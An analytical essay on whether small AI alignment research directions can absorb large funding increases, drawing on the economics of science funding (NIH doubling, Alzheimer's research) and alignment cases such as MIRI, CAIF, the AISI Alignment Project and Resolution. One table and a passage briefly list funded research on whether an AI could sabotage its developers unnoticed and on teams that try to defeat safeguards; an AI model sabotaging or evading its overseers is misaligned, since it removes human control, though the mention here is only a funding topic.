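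Donors still have to decide which evaluators to trust. Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't know any of them spend about ten hours reading their reasoning and watching their debates. That may be enough for the donor to notice careless thinking, but not to judge whether an evaluator is right about algebraic geometry. Of the seven evaluators Habryka named for the first round, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky come from MIRI. They know agent foundations as well as anyone but also have a stake in it. Lightcone Commons acknowledges that there are few reliable ways to tell good grants from bad ones, and that many projects need an expert to evaluate them. It had completed its first round by November 2026, too recently for anyone to know how well the grants will turn out.

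### Outside reviewers

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked why AI safety funders don't make more use of part-time external reviewers, as funders in other fields do. In the example, if two reviewers are each right 80% of the time and the funder requires both to approve, it makes 64 good grants and 36 bad ones. The share of good grants rises from 31% with one such reviewer to 64%, almost as high as with a single reviewer who is right 95% of the time, but the funder also rejects 36 good proposals. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes, and two former students of the same mentor might well make the same ones.

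Outsiders are most useful for checking technical quality. In 2016, Open Philanthropy used eight academics to help assess how much progress MIRI had made, while its own advisers also considered whether the research would reduce the risks from AI. A geometer can judge whether a proof in singular learning theory is correct and difficult without having a view on whether it will make AI safer.

The best judges of whether work is relevant may be researchers who have left the direction, because they know the problems and no longer depend on the grants. Habryka, for example, hopes to recruit Eric Neyman, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center. Former researchers may still be friends with the applicants. They may also have left because they lost faith in the work, so a funder should ask why they left.

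### Less investigation

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less instead of hiring more grantmakers, and someone suggested in reply that AI safety funders had already become less rigorous over the past year. Investigating less looks unwise for unfamiliar research. If hurried reviews cut accuracy from 80% to 70% in the example, the return per dollar falls from 1.5 times the bar to about 1.0. The funder could make many more grants, but each dollar would do hardly more good than a dollar spent at the bar.

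Renewals are different, because the funder already knows the grantee. If 60% of renewals were good, a funder that approved all of them without review would still earn three times the bar. It could check familiar groups quickly and spend the time it saved on directions it doesn't understand. Coefficient Giving already makes some renewals quickly, but others take longer because its staff also advise grantees on plans and hiring, which may be worth more than the checking.

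## What happened when other sciences received sudden increases in funding?

Governments have rapidly increased funding for a science several times, and economists have studied the results. These sciences had budgets more than a thousand times larger than that of a ten-person alignment direction, so not all of the lessons carry over. But some of the increases happened decades ago, long enough to see how they turned out.

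### Higher pay

Most research spending goes on salaries. If the number of scientists can't rise quickly, a government that wants more research has to bid for existing scientists. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) tested this by comparing changes in US government research spending with the wages that scientists and engineers reported in a household survey.

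Federal research spending grew by 11% relative to GDP during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%, according to *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001). Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and got no such rise (*rerouting the pork barrel*, a magazine-style account of the research). This contrast makes it more likely that defence research, rather than a general boom, pushed up pay.

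Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. A programme that economists credited with 150 extra projects might therefore have produced only 100 to 115. The spending also raised wages at firms that received no government money. A computer manufacturer, for example, had to pay its electrical engineers more because defence contractors also wanted them, so some of the new public research replaced private research.

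These are short-run effects. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) expect higher pay to eventually attract more people into science. The share of a funding increase that turns into research therefore depends on how many people the higher pay attracts and how soon.

### Romer's argument about supply

Romer starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage. If their number is fixed, extra spending can only raise wages. If instead each 1% rise in pay brings in ε% more researchers, where ε is the elasticity of supply, doubling the spending multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1 + ε)).

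| Elasticity of supply (ε) | Rise in pay when spending doubles | Rise in the number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |

Romer complained that the US had spent two decades subsidising the demand for scientists, through tax credits and grants to firms, without asking whether universities would train more of them. Students may not even know what scientists earn. Romer had an assistant start applications to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, and none disclosed its graduates' salaries. Seven of the ten leading business schools included salaries in their application packets.

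Romer also thought universities were discouraging students who wanted to study science. Among white students, 21% started university intending to take a degree in natural science or engineering, but only 13% of those who graduated had earned one. He suspected that universities with permanent staff in other subjects had little reason to expand science teaching, and cited harsher grading as one sign of this. In a sample of selective universities, 54% of students in the relevant mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85% in English.

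When the supply of scientists did grow, much of the growth came from abroad. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. Foreign students accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Their number rose from 4,500 to 9,000, while the number of US citizens rose from 8,000 to 10,000.

Defenders of the subsidies could reply that money also buys equipment. Romer answered that equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending, and that a government could subsidise it directly for much less. Defenders could also argue that grants move scientists from worse projects to better ones, even if the total number of scientists stays the same. Romer noted that even strong supporters hesitated to say that governments choose projects better than markets do. But the argument about moving scientists applies well to a neglected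 alignment direction, because its funder only needs to persuade a few existing mathematicians to work on a problem that other employers undervalue.

Romer wanted governments to pay directly to increase the supply of scientists and engineers, for example with training grants to universities and better fellowships for graduate students. His example of a success was computer science, which government support helped establish as an academic discipline in the 1960s. He thought people were still discovering how large the benefits were forty years later.

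### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Growth slowed to 3% in 2004 and stopped by 2006, so inflation steadily reduced what the budget could buy.

Freeman and Van Reenen tracked R01 grants, which pay for a scientist to run a laboratory and which many biomedical careers depend on.

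| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people who had never held one | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the NIH's budget was growing, applications and awards rose together and success rates hardly changed. After 2003, applications kept rising while awards fell. By 2006, the NIH was making 4% fewer of these awards than in 1998, even though it had about twice as much money.

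One reason is that grants had become larger. The average award for a new project rose by 59% between 1997 and 2003, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the number of these awards rose by 30%. Some of the increase in size was inflation, and some may have paid for better equipment or more assistants, so these figures don't show how much went into pay. But larger grants left the NIH with less money to fund additional scientists once its budget stopped growing.

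Scientists responded to the worse odds by applying more often. The average new award took 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which the best scientists submit one proposal because they are nearly sure to win, while others submit two to improve their chances. When awards become scarce, some of the best scientists lose confidence and start submitting two as well. Everyone then spends more time writing proposals and has less time to review other people's.

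The National Science Foundation had the same problem even though its budget did not double. It raised its average award by 72% between 1997 and 2006, partly so that scientists would spend less time on applications, but increased the number of awards by only 13%. Scientists who won an award submitted an average of 2.2 proposals each, up from 1.7.

Much of the harm fell on young researchers. In biomedical laboratories, senior scientists win the grants while graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorate) do most of the practical work. The number of postdocs in biology grew by 18% during the doubling of the NIH budget, and many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought no more than 20 to 30% of those in the 2000s could expect to. The average age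 at which a scientist won a first R01 grant rose from 37 in the mid-1980s to almost 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for this long trend, but they criticise the NIH for not using the new money to reverse it.

It is hard to show that doubling the NIH's budget produced more science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump, and biology and medicine didn't gain a larger share of American scientific papers. But nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money, and counting papers misses any improvement in their quality. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude only that the NIH probably would have gotten more from the money if the increase had been more gradual.

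### Why trouble starts when growth stops

A budget doesn't have to fall for young researchers to run out of jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen show this with a formula that economists use for machinery:

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Here K is the number of working scientists, I is the number who start that year, and δ is the share who leave each year. Suppose a field has 100 scientists, 10% leave each year, and the goal is to reach 200. To grow by 20 a year for five years, the field must recruit 30 people in the first year and 38 in the fifth, including replacements for those who leave. In the sixth year it needs only 20 recruits, even though its budget has not fallen. A training programme that was expanded to produce 38 graduates a year would then produce almost twice as many as there are jobs.

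If the field takes ten years instead, recruitment rises to 29 a year before it falls to 20. Slower growth is also less disruptive, because setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as hard as setting up one. Economists often assume that the cost of such changes rises with the square of their size, in which case ten steps of 10 people cost half as much in total as five steps of 20.

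Increasing funding slowly means the research arrives later. Freeman and Van Reenen thought the delay was worthwhile in biomedicine, and suggested that universities put part of each grant into a reserve that could support researchers when budgets level off. They also wanted funders to favour a younger scientist over an equally good older one. Scientists learn from the work a grant funds, and younger ones have more years to use what they learn.

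### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder who can't wait for new scientists to finish training can try to attract existing ones from other subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money this takes, using the NIH's requests for applications. Each request sets money aside for research on a listed subject, and scientists can compete for it or propose whatever they like through the ordinary process.

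Myers used software that compares the topics in a scientist's published papers with those in the request. Two documents score as similar if both often use the same rare topics. He then estimated how the size of the fund and the request's distance from scientists' past work affected whether they applied, accounting for the greater competition that a bigger fund attracts.

Scientists' choice of topic depended far more on how close it was to their earlier work than on how much funding it offered. Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took a fourfold increase in funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, puts the increase at $1 million a year.

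One standard deviation is a small change of subject. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The scientist could next test a dengue vaccine in the same species, or move a little further and test a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The DNA vaccine project would need about four times as much money to be as attractive as the dengue project.

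Changing research topics is hard partly because a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and partly because of what scientists know and enjoy. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a request had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Most of the response to a request for applications therefore comes from a small group whose work already resembles the requested research.

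Myers may have overestimated the cost of drawing scientists to an attractive subject. NIH staff told him that they use these requests to fill gaps in what they fund, and one institute's director said they help to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Some of those fields were presumably neglected because scientists found them dull or difficult. An alignment direction could be neglected for the same reason, or because few scientists have heard of it, in which case drawing them to it might cost less than Myers estimated.

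Factors other than money also keep outsiders away. Myers describes research by Azoulay and colleagues, who found that after scientists die unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring subjects move into the subject they worked on, perhaps because they face less competition or because fewer established figures are guarding the field.

### The surge in Alzheimer's research

American research on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias is the closest parallel to a funder picking out one neglected direction. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* reports that NIH spending on it, adjusted for inflation, rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, while funding for all 46 diseases in the comparison rose by only 10%. Most of the growth came after 2015. NIH (2024) reports a sixfold increase between 2015 and 2023, or about 25% a year. The Federation of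 American Scientists credits the earmarked money partly to skilful lobbying, so the timing of the increase didn't depend only on how ready researchers were to use it.

Many scientists entered the field quickly. Between 2015 and 2018, the National Institute on Aging, which leads this work at the NIH, gave 860 R01 awards to 695 scientists. About 264 of them (38%) were new to the subject, and 59% of these newcomers already had NIH funding in another discipline. Roughly 156 established scientists, more than a fifth of the recipients, therefore moved in within four years.

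Newcomers to dementia research also worked on less popular topics. Almost half of the awards went to work on the molecular causes of dementia, but newcomers won 70% of the awards for research on how the brain ages, 50% for studies of whole populations and 42% for research on care.

These numbers seem to conflict with Myers's estimate that even a small change of subject is expensive, but the sums were very large and many of the newcomers may not have moved far. A scientist who has spent years on the ageing of blood vessels can apply the same methods to dementia. The NIH also pays for smaller moves. In 2023 it added 203 supplements, worth $70.5 million in total or about $350,000 each, to grants on other subjects so that the recipients could include some work on dementia. Other scientists may just have described their existing research differently. The counts of grant winners don't measure how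 much anyone's research changed or how good it was.

A decade of growth hasn't removed every shortage in Alzheimer's research. GrantExec's *Small Research Grant Program for the Next Generation of Researchers* describes an NIH scheme that responds to a "known shortage of researchers" in the field. It offers newcomers up to $100,000 a year for two years, enough to gather the first results they need for a full-sized application. Mentors seem easier to find, since an established field has many senior scientists. When the coordinating centre for American Alzheimer's research centres offered to find mentors for applicants to its award for new investigators, 82% of applicants asked for one and got one (NACC, 2025).

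Drug trials are also limited by the supply of patients. In January 2024, 164 trials of Alzheimer's drugs required a total of 51,398 participants, according to *The Alzheimer's Association TrialMatch*. A funder that pays for more trials also has to help them find volunteers.

Alzheimer's research hasn't been through a bust like the one in 2003, but its funding growth has slowed sharply. The Alzheimer's Association's *Congress Renews Commitment to Alzheimer's and Dementia Research with $100 Million Increase* (2026) reports that Congress agreed in January 2026 to add $100 million for the year. That is an increase of less than 3% on a budget of about $3.8 billion. If growth stays this low, people who entered the field during the surge may soon face the same competition for grants that biomedical scientists faced after 2003.

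### Evidence that extra money worked

The best evidence for the benefits of extra grants comes from a quirk in how the NIH divides its budget. Myers explains that reviewers rank each application against others in the same kind of science, such as research on how bacteria cause disease. The application then competes for money with others on the same disease, which may come from quite different sciences. As a result, the NIH can fund only one of two applications that reviewers rated equally, and an area of research sometimes receives extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

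Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat used these windfalls to measure the effect of extra funding, and found that an additional $10 million led private firms to take out two to three more patents (study included in Myers 2024, *The Economics of Science*). Because the windfalls funded applications that would otherwise have narrowly missed out, this approximates the marginal return. It is strong evidence that extra research money does not all go to higher pay.

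Jacob and Lefgren, whose work Freeman and Van Reenen describe, also compared scientists who narrowly won or lost grants, using NIH applicants between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant had only a small effect on how much a scientist published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. This is compatible with the earlier, more encouraging result if many of the losers found money elsewhere. In that case, a grant changes little for the person who wins it but still adds to the total amount of research.

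Myers also found that scientists who went after targeted grants seemed to be more productive than those who applied in the ordinary way, perhaps by enough to more than make up for the extra cost he had warned about. In an earlier draft he was more cautious, and judged the costs and benefits of the two kinds of grant to be about equal.

Large fields can also have good projects waiting for money. In 2006 the National Science Foundation turned down highly rated proposals worth $2 billion, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. It could have funded many of them without first training more researchers. But all this evidence concerns modest additions to a large, established system, so it doesn't show that a field can double in five years without losing quality.

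Foreign aid offers a longer record of large increases, but economists disagree about how to interpret it. They commonly compare each country's growth with the aid it receives and with the square of that aid. If the squared term has a negative effect, returns fall as aid rises and eventually reach the saturation point that Barder was wary of. Published estimates of that point differ by a factor of three. Few countries receive so much aid, and those that do are often recovering from a war or a disaster, which may explain both the aid and the slow growth. The results also depend on which countries and years economists include. Returns probably fall at high volumes of aid, but economists can't say precisely at what level.

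### What carries over to a small alignment direction

A direction of ten to fifty people is too small to change what mathematicians or programmers earn. For example, the learning-theoretic agenda could hire three more mathematicians without noticeably affecting mathematicians' pay. The ε in the table above is high for juniors, since many more apply than the field can take. It is close to zero for mentors, at least for a few years, so bidding for them mostly raises their pay.

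In alignment, the effect that Goolsbee found on private firms falls instead on nonprofits, which have to compete as private companies raise pay. A philanthropist can't avoid this by spending cautiously, because the companies will keep hiring regardless.

Switching to alignment should be easier than switching subjects within biomedicine. A mathematician has no laboratory to re-equip, and many machine-learning researchers could start on scalable oversight with the skills and software they already have. But the mathematician still has to learn a new subject and want to work on it. Myers's results suggest looking for the few people whose work is already closest, such as geometers for singular learning theory, rather than offering a large sum to mathematicians in general. They also suggest that stating a direction's problems in terms researchers already use can attract them without higher pay,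 because it makes the switch smaller.

The Alzheimer's figures are encouraging because they show that established scientists will change subject, and alignment has little evidence of this. But those scientists could stay at their own universities, keep their colleagues and apply to the agency that already funded them. A professor moving into alignment theory may not be able to do the same. Many biomedical scientists also badly needed money by 2015, while a successful machine-learning researcher has plenty of well-paid alternatives.

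Training is quicker in alignment than in biomedicine. Biomedical scientists in 2005 typically got their first R01 grant in their forties, whereas a junior alignment researcher might become a mentor after about three years. A small direction could therefore grow faster than biomedicine without the same strain, but perhaps not as fast as the available funding. The NIH budget grew about 14% a year during its doubling, and Alzheimer's funding grew 25% a year during its surge. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is expected to more than triple in 2026.

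A field of any size needs more recruits while it is growing quickly than it does afterward, and this may affect a small direction sooner. Suppose a direction of ten people, 10% of whom leave each year, gets enough money to reach 20 people in two years. It must recruit six or seven people a year during that time, and only two a year afterward. If it takes five years to reach 20, it never needs more than four a year. AI companies hire people with these skills, so trainees who can't find a job in the direction will probably suffer less than the postdocs did.

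## What happened when large sums were offered to small alignment directions?

Alignment has a much shorter funding history than biomedicine, but several funders have offered large sums to a small group or a new direction. The oldest case began in 2017 and is the only one that has run long enough for the people involved to say whether it worked.

### MIRI's hiring drive

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received unusually large donations in 2017, partly because cryptocurrency prices were high. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that it could expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires". It aimed to add about ten researchers in two years.

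MIRI planned for most of the new staff to work on software-building research directions it had just started, rather than on agent foundations. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), these directions gained more from a larger team and needed skills that were much easier to hire for. MIRI (2018) was therefore trying to recruit from a much wider pool of engineers and computer scientists than before.

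MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, almost $1 million more than it had planned and nearly 80% more than its 2017 budget. Much of the extra money went on recruitment. MIRI ran eight free workshops for programmers, spent about $170,000 on nine interns, raised some low salaries and moved to a bigger office. Of the people who attended a workshop that year, one joined the staff, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

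The hiring drive almost reached its target. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight researchers and expected a ninth in February, which would bring the team to 20 (MIRI, 2019). Its spending per researcher roughly doubled, from about $190,000 in 2017 to $370,000 in 2020, although the later figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, reported at the end of 2019 that progress was steady but slower than he had expected. MIRI still believed that more researchers would speed up the work, and planned to hire another ten by the end of 2021. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI raised about $6.4 million that year but held no formal winter fundraiser,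 because it no longer had a firm plan to offer donors.

So neither money nor hiring held the project back. Soares, who was in charge, suggested three possible causes: MIRI had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. In the first case, better management or more experienced supervisors might have helped. In the other two, the direction had little promise and more hiring wouldn't have helped. By then MIRI had spent about $17 million in three years on all its activities, and Soares still couldn't tell which explanation was right.

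An outside funder would have found it even harder, because MIRI kept most of this research private. The secrecy also kept outsiders from working on the direction's problems the way they later did with ELK, so it could grow only as fast as MIRI hired.

The spending had some useful by-products. Several workshop participants joined other safety organisations. A MIRI intern, three outside collaborators and one member of staff wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which MIRI's agent foundations lead considered as important as the group's own main introduction to the subject. The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 included Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. That work came from outside the big new project. Most of the project's results stayed private, so the comparison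 isn't entirely fair, but MIRI's smaller and older lines of research clearly remained productive while most of its attention was elsewhere.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's unspent money

In 2021 the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). The foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, such as how two AI agents might bargain for different owners without harming everyone else.

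Donors have paid CAIF in yearly instalments, and it has spent the money more slowly than it came in, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* and CAIF's own accounts.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| Total spending | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |
| Of which, grants to institutions | None | £1.80 million | £0.75 million |
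| Reserves at the end of the year | £2.46 million | £2.08 million | £2.72 million |

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) spent 62% of its income over the three years. It aims to keep at least three months of running costs in reserve, or about £150,000. By the end of 2024 it had 18 times that much, which its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes as "way in excess" of the policy.

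The slow start was probably due to a lack of staff. Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists two grants from 2021, which helped set up research groups at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, and none that began in 2022. In 2023 the foundation hired a programme manager, an operations manager and a managing director. It committed £1.81 million to new research that year, more than its target, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The grants went to researchers at universities such as Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley.

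CAIF expected to commit up to £1.57 million in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. It opened four rounds and received more than 350 applications. It funded three of them, worth £657,000 in total, and asked two other applicants to revise proposals that might add another £170,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* reports that a large majority of proposals fell outside its subject, even though CAIF had deliberately defined it broadly. Many of the rest didn't match its priorities. Some had promising parts, but several applicants never applied again after CAIF rejected them with encouragement and advice. For every proposal it funded, CAIF asked for changes or attached conditions.

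Reviewing the proposals took a lot of expert time. CAIF had too few technical staff and hired contractors to help. The senior researchers who advised it were mostly volunteers with other priorities and were sometimes unavailable. CAIF also wrote detailed feedback for many rejected applicants, and some of them took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted hopeless proposals.

CAIF was therefore limited both by applicants not knowing which problems it cared about and by having too few reviewers to help the better applicants improve. A shortage of interested people seems less likely. In the same year, CAIF received 150 applications for a new PhD fellowship and judged 30% of them, about 45, relevant and of high quality. It accepted 16 of these and fully funded eight. But the fellowship applicants were students who needed supervision, while the main grant programme needed researchers who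 could already run a project.

For 2025, CAIF listed specific research areas, asked for short proposals first, and gave feedback only to the best applicants. It also added grants of up to £100,000 for early-career researchers. Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists three grants that began that year and mentions four more that it had not yet described by July. Seven grants in about half a year is a clear improvement on three in all of 2024, although the three 2025 grants with published amounts were each worth less than £75,000. The first early-career grant went to an associate professor, which may mean that suitable younger applicants were still scarce.

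Larger sums are now on offer. In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Grants can be up to $1 million each, according to the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. The fund's awards will be a better guide than the 2024 figures to how much money the direction can use today.

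It is also too soon to know how much good the earlier grants did. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the projects had not finished and that such research usually takes years to show benefits.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an open call, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Partners that joined later, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, raised the total to £27 million.

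According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability, and chose 101 for the next stage. Its staff then helped these applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers studied the full proposals, and a moderation board made the final comparison. AISI funded 60 projects, about one in 13 of the original applications, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

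The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are well-known economists who study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. Their project applies the same methods to questions about AI systems, such as what an AI should remember or forget. Another grant supports LawZero's Scientist AI, in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

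This is some of the best evidence so far that established scientists will work on alignment if they can do it from their own universities. It has the same weakness as the Alzheimer's figures, because some of these scientists may have changed subject only slightly. For instance, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop makes AI systems more predictable. That may be the right use of their time, but it is a smaller change than learning a new field.

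AISI awarded all of its money, so no capacity limit stopped it from spending. It is harder to tell whether the weakest of the 60 funded projects was good enough, because there are no results yet and AISI has not explained why it turned down the other 41 finalists. If those finalists were nearly as good as the winners, the field could have used about £18 million more, at the average grant of £450,000.

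The Alignment Project succeeded where CAIF had struggled in 2024, and its methods may be part of the reason. AISI published a research agenda for applicants and improved the best proposals before the final decision. CAIF had reached similar conclusions by the end of 2024, when it announced its own two-stage process. AISI's scope was also far wider, so a proposal in economics or learning theory that CAIF would have had to reject as off-topic could suit the Alignment Project well.

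When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gave no reason for the change. Its alignment team ran the project, and two of the team's members, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, have helped to found Resolution with AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. There is no evidence that their departure caused the decision or that the decision caused their departure.

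The gap matters more to newcomers than to established alignment researchers. An economist who has just learned enough about alignment to run a two-year project can't count on a second grant from the same programme, and may go back to economics. AISI also offered grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which means a lot of conversations across sixty projects.

### Open Philanthropy's call for proposals

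Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set out to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety in five months, with substantially more available if enough good applications came in. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could ask for anything from a little computing power to the cost of a new research organisation. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million.

Of the 21 research areas in the call, Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites and three as subject to a high bar.

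| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Favourite (8 areas) | Testing whether an AI could sabotage its developers unnoticed; estimating the chance of rare misbehaviour from a model's internals |
| Unmarked (10 areas) | Monitoring a model's internal activity; the theory of why training produces some behaviours and not others |
| High bar (3 areas) | More transparent designs for AI models; conceptual work on AI risk; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

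Some small theoretical directions fared better than others. Estimating rare misbehaviour, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's work, was one of Open Philanthropy's favourites. Singular learning theory fits the area on why training produces particular behaviours, which was neither a favourite nor held to the high bar. Agent foundations would probably have fallen under conceptual work or new approaches, both of which faced the high bar. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for new organisations than for other kinds of grant, so someone who wanted to start a group around a new idea had to clear both bars.

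Open Philanthropy said its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank the most important research. This was sensible for a team that had to judge many proposals quickly, but it also made Open Philanthropy less likely to invite proposals in directions no evaluator understood, however much money those directions could have used.

Applicants in a favoured area received much more help in writing a good proposal. In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy told anyone proposing a test of sabotage to describe a set of realistic tasks, a team to design safeguards and a team to try to defeat them. It also suggested several projects. Someone with an entirely new approach to superintelligence had to supply this structure themselves.

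The call was "partly an experiment" to find out how much demand there was for funding. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many people applied or how it divided the money between areas. Individual awards are public, such as $1.1 million to Redwood Research to support work with outside researchers. But they don't show whether the high-bar areas received few good proposals, which would suggest a capacity limit, or many good proposals that Open Philanthropy rejected, which would suggest misallocation.

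Open Philanthropy's technical grants rose greatly in 2025, so the call probably had no trouble attracting projects overall, but the rise doesn't show whether any single small direction had trouble. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could answer much of the question by publishing the number of applications and awards in each of the 21 areas.

### An award that ARIA cancelled

Money can also go unspent because the work it was meant to fund has become less valuable. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to use AI to build systems whose safety people can check with mathematical proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of that sum, to a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning the programme needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

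ARIA cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before it was due to choose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple says he would probably have selected nobody. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to develop would soon appear in ordinary commercial models. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the CTO suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

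In the model introduced at the start, q had fallen while c stayed the same. The programme may have had excellent applicants, and more mentors or clearer problems would not have saved the award. Someone who saw only the accounts might reasonably have concluded that the direction couldn't use £18 million.

ARIA instead broadened another part of the programme, a set of tools for writing and checking proofs about complex systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the tools is a firewall with mathematically proven security, which could protect power grids and water systems. ARIA now funds teams to build secure software in eight-week cycles and pays a separate team to attack it. The agency will therefore learn quickly whether this work is any good, whereas a large research group would have needed years to produce results.

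If Dalrymple's forecast was right, cancelling the award was probably the right decision. But the teams had already spent months on proposals for it. Researchers who see this happen, or who wait for a grant round that doesn't open, have reason to be more cautious the next time a funder invites them to change direction.

### Resolution and conditional funding

The largest sum went to the newest organisation, Resolution. In 2026 Coefficient Giving granted it $160 million, slightly more than Resolution had initially hoped to raise. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million of this outright. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

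Open Philanthropy had earlier given Timaeus, where several of Resolution's founders worked, two grants totaling $1.557 million, about 1% of the new sum. Those grants probably made the larger one easier to approve, because the funder already knew these founders and had seen how they used money. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Grantmakers normally handle $30–60 million each per year, so $160 million is as much as three to five of them would handle in a year, and backing a large group the funder already knows saves a lot of staff time.

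Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. At $300,000 each, 60 people would cost $18 million a year, and $108 million would cover six years at that rate. But Resolution will pay more than most nonprofits and plans to spend heavily on computing, so it can use far more than $18 million a year.

#### Why make part of a grant conditional?

A funder who doesn't know how much a direction can use risks offering too much or too little. Suppose the first dollar does five times as much good as the bar requires (q = 5), and the direction's capacity is equally likely to be c = 1 or c = 5. It can then use either $4 million or $20 million a year. The table gives the value of each grant minus what the same money would have achieved at the bar.

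| Yearly grant | If c = 1 | If c = 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 4.0 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| $20 million | −4.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 |
| $4 million, plus $16 million if capacity proves to be high | 4.0 | 20.2 | 12.1 |

The small grant is too small if capacity is high, and the large one wastes money if capacity is low. The conditional grant does much better than either because the funder pays the extra $16 million only when the direction can use it. The recipient also benefits because it can plan for growth without looking for another funder.

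A conditional grant is better than offering $20 million at the start only if a direction with little capacity can't meet the condition. A condition based purely on hiring is easy to check, but it would have released nearly all the money to MIRI, which hired nine of the ten researchers it wanted and whose main project still failed. The details of Resolution's conditions aren't public, and they may well include some judgement about the quality of the people it hires.

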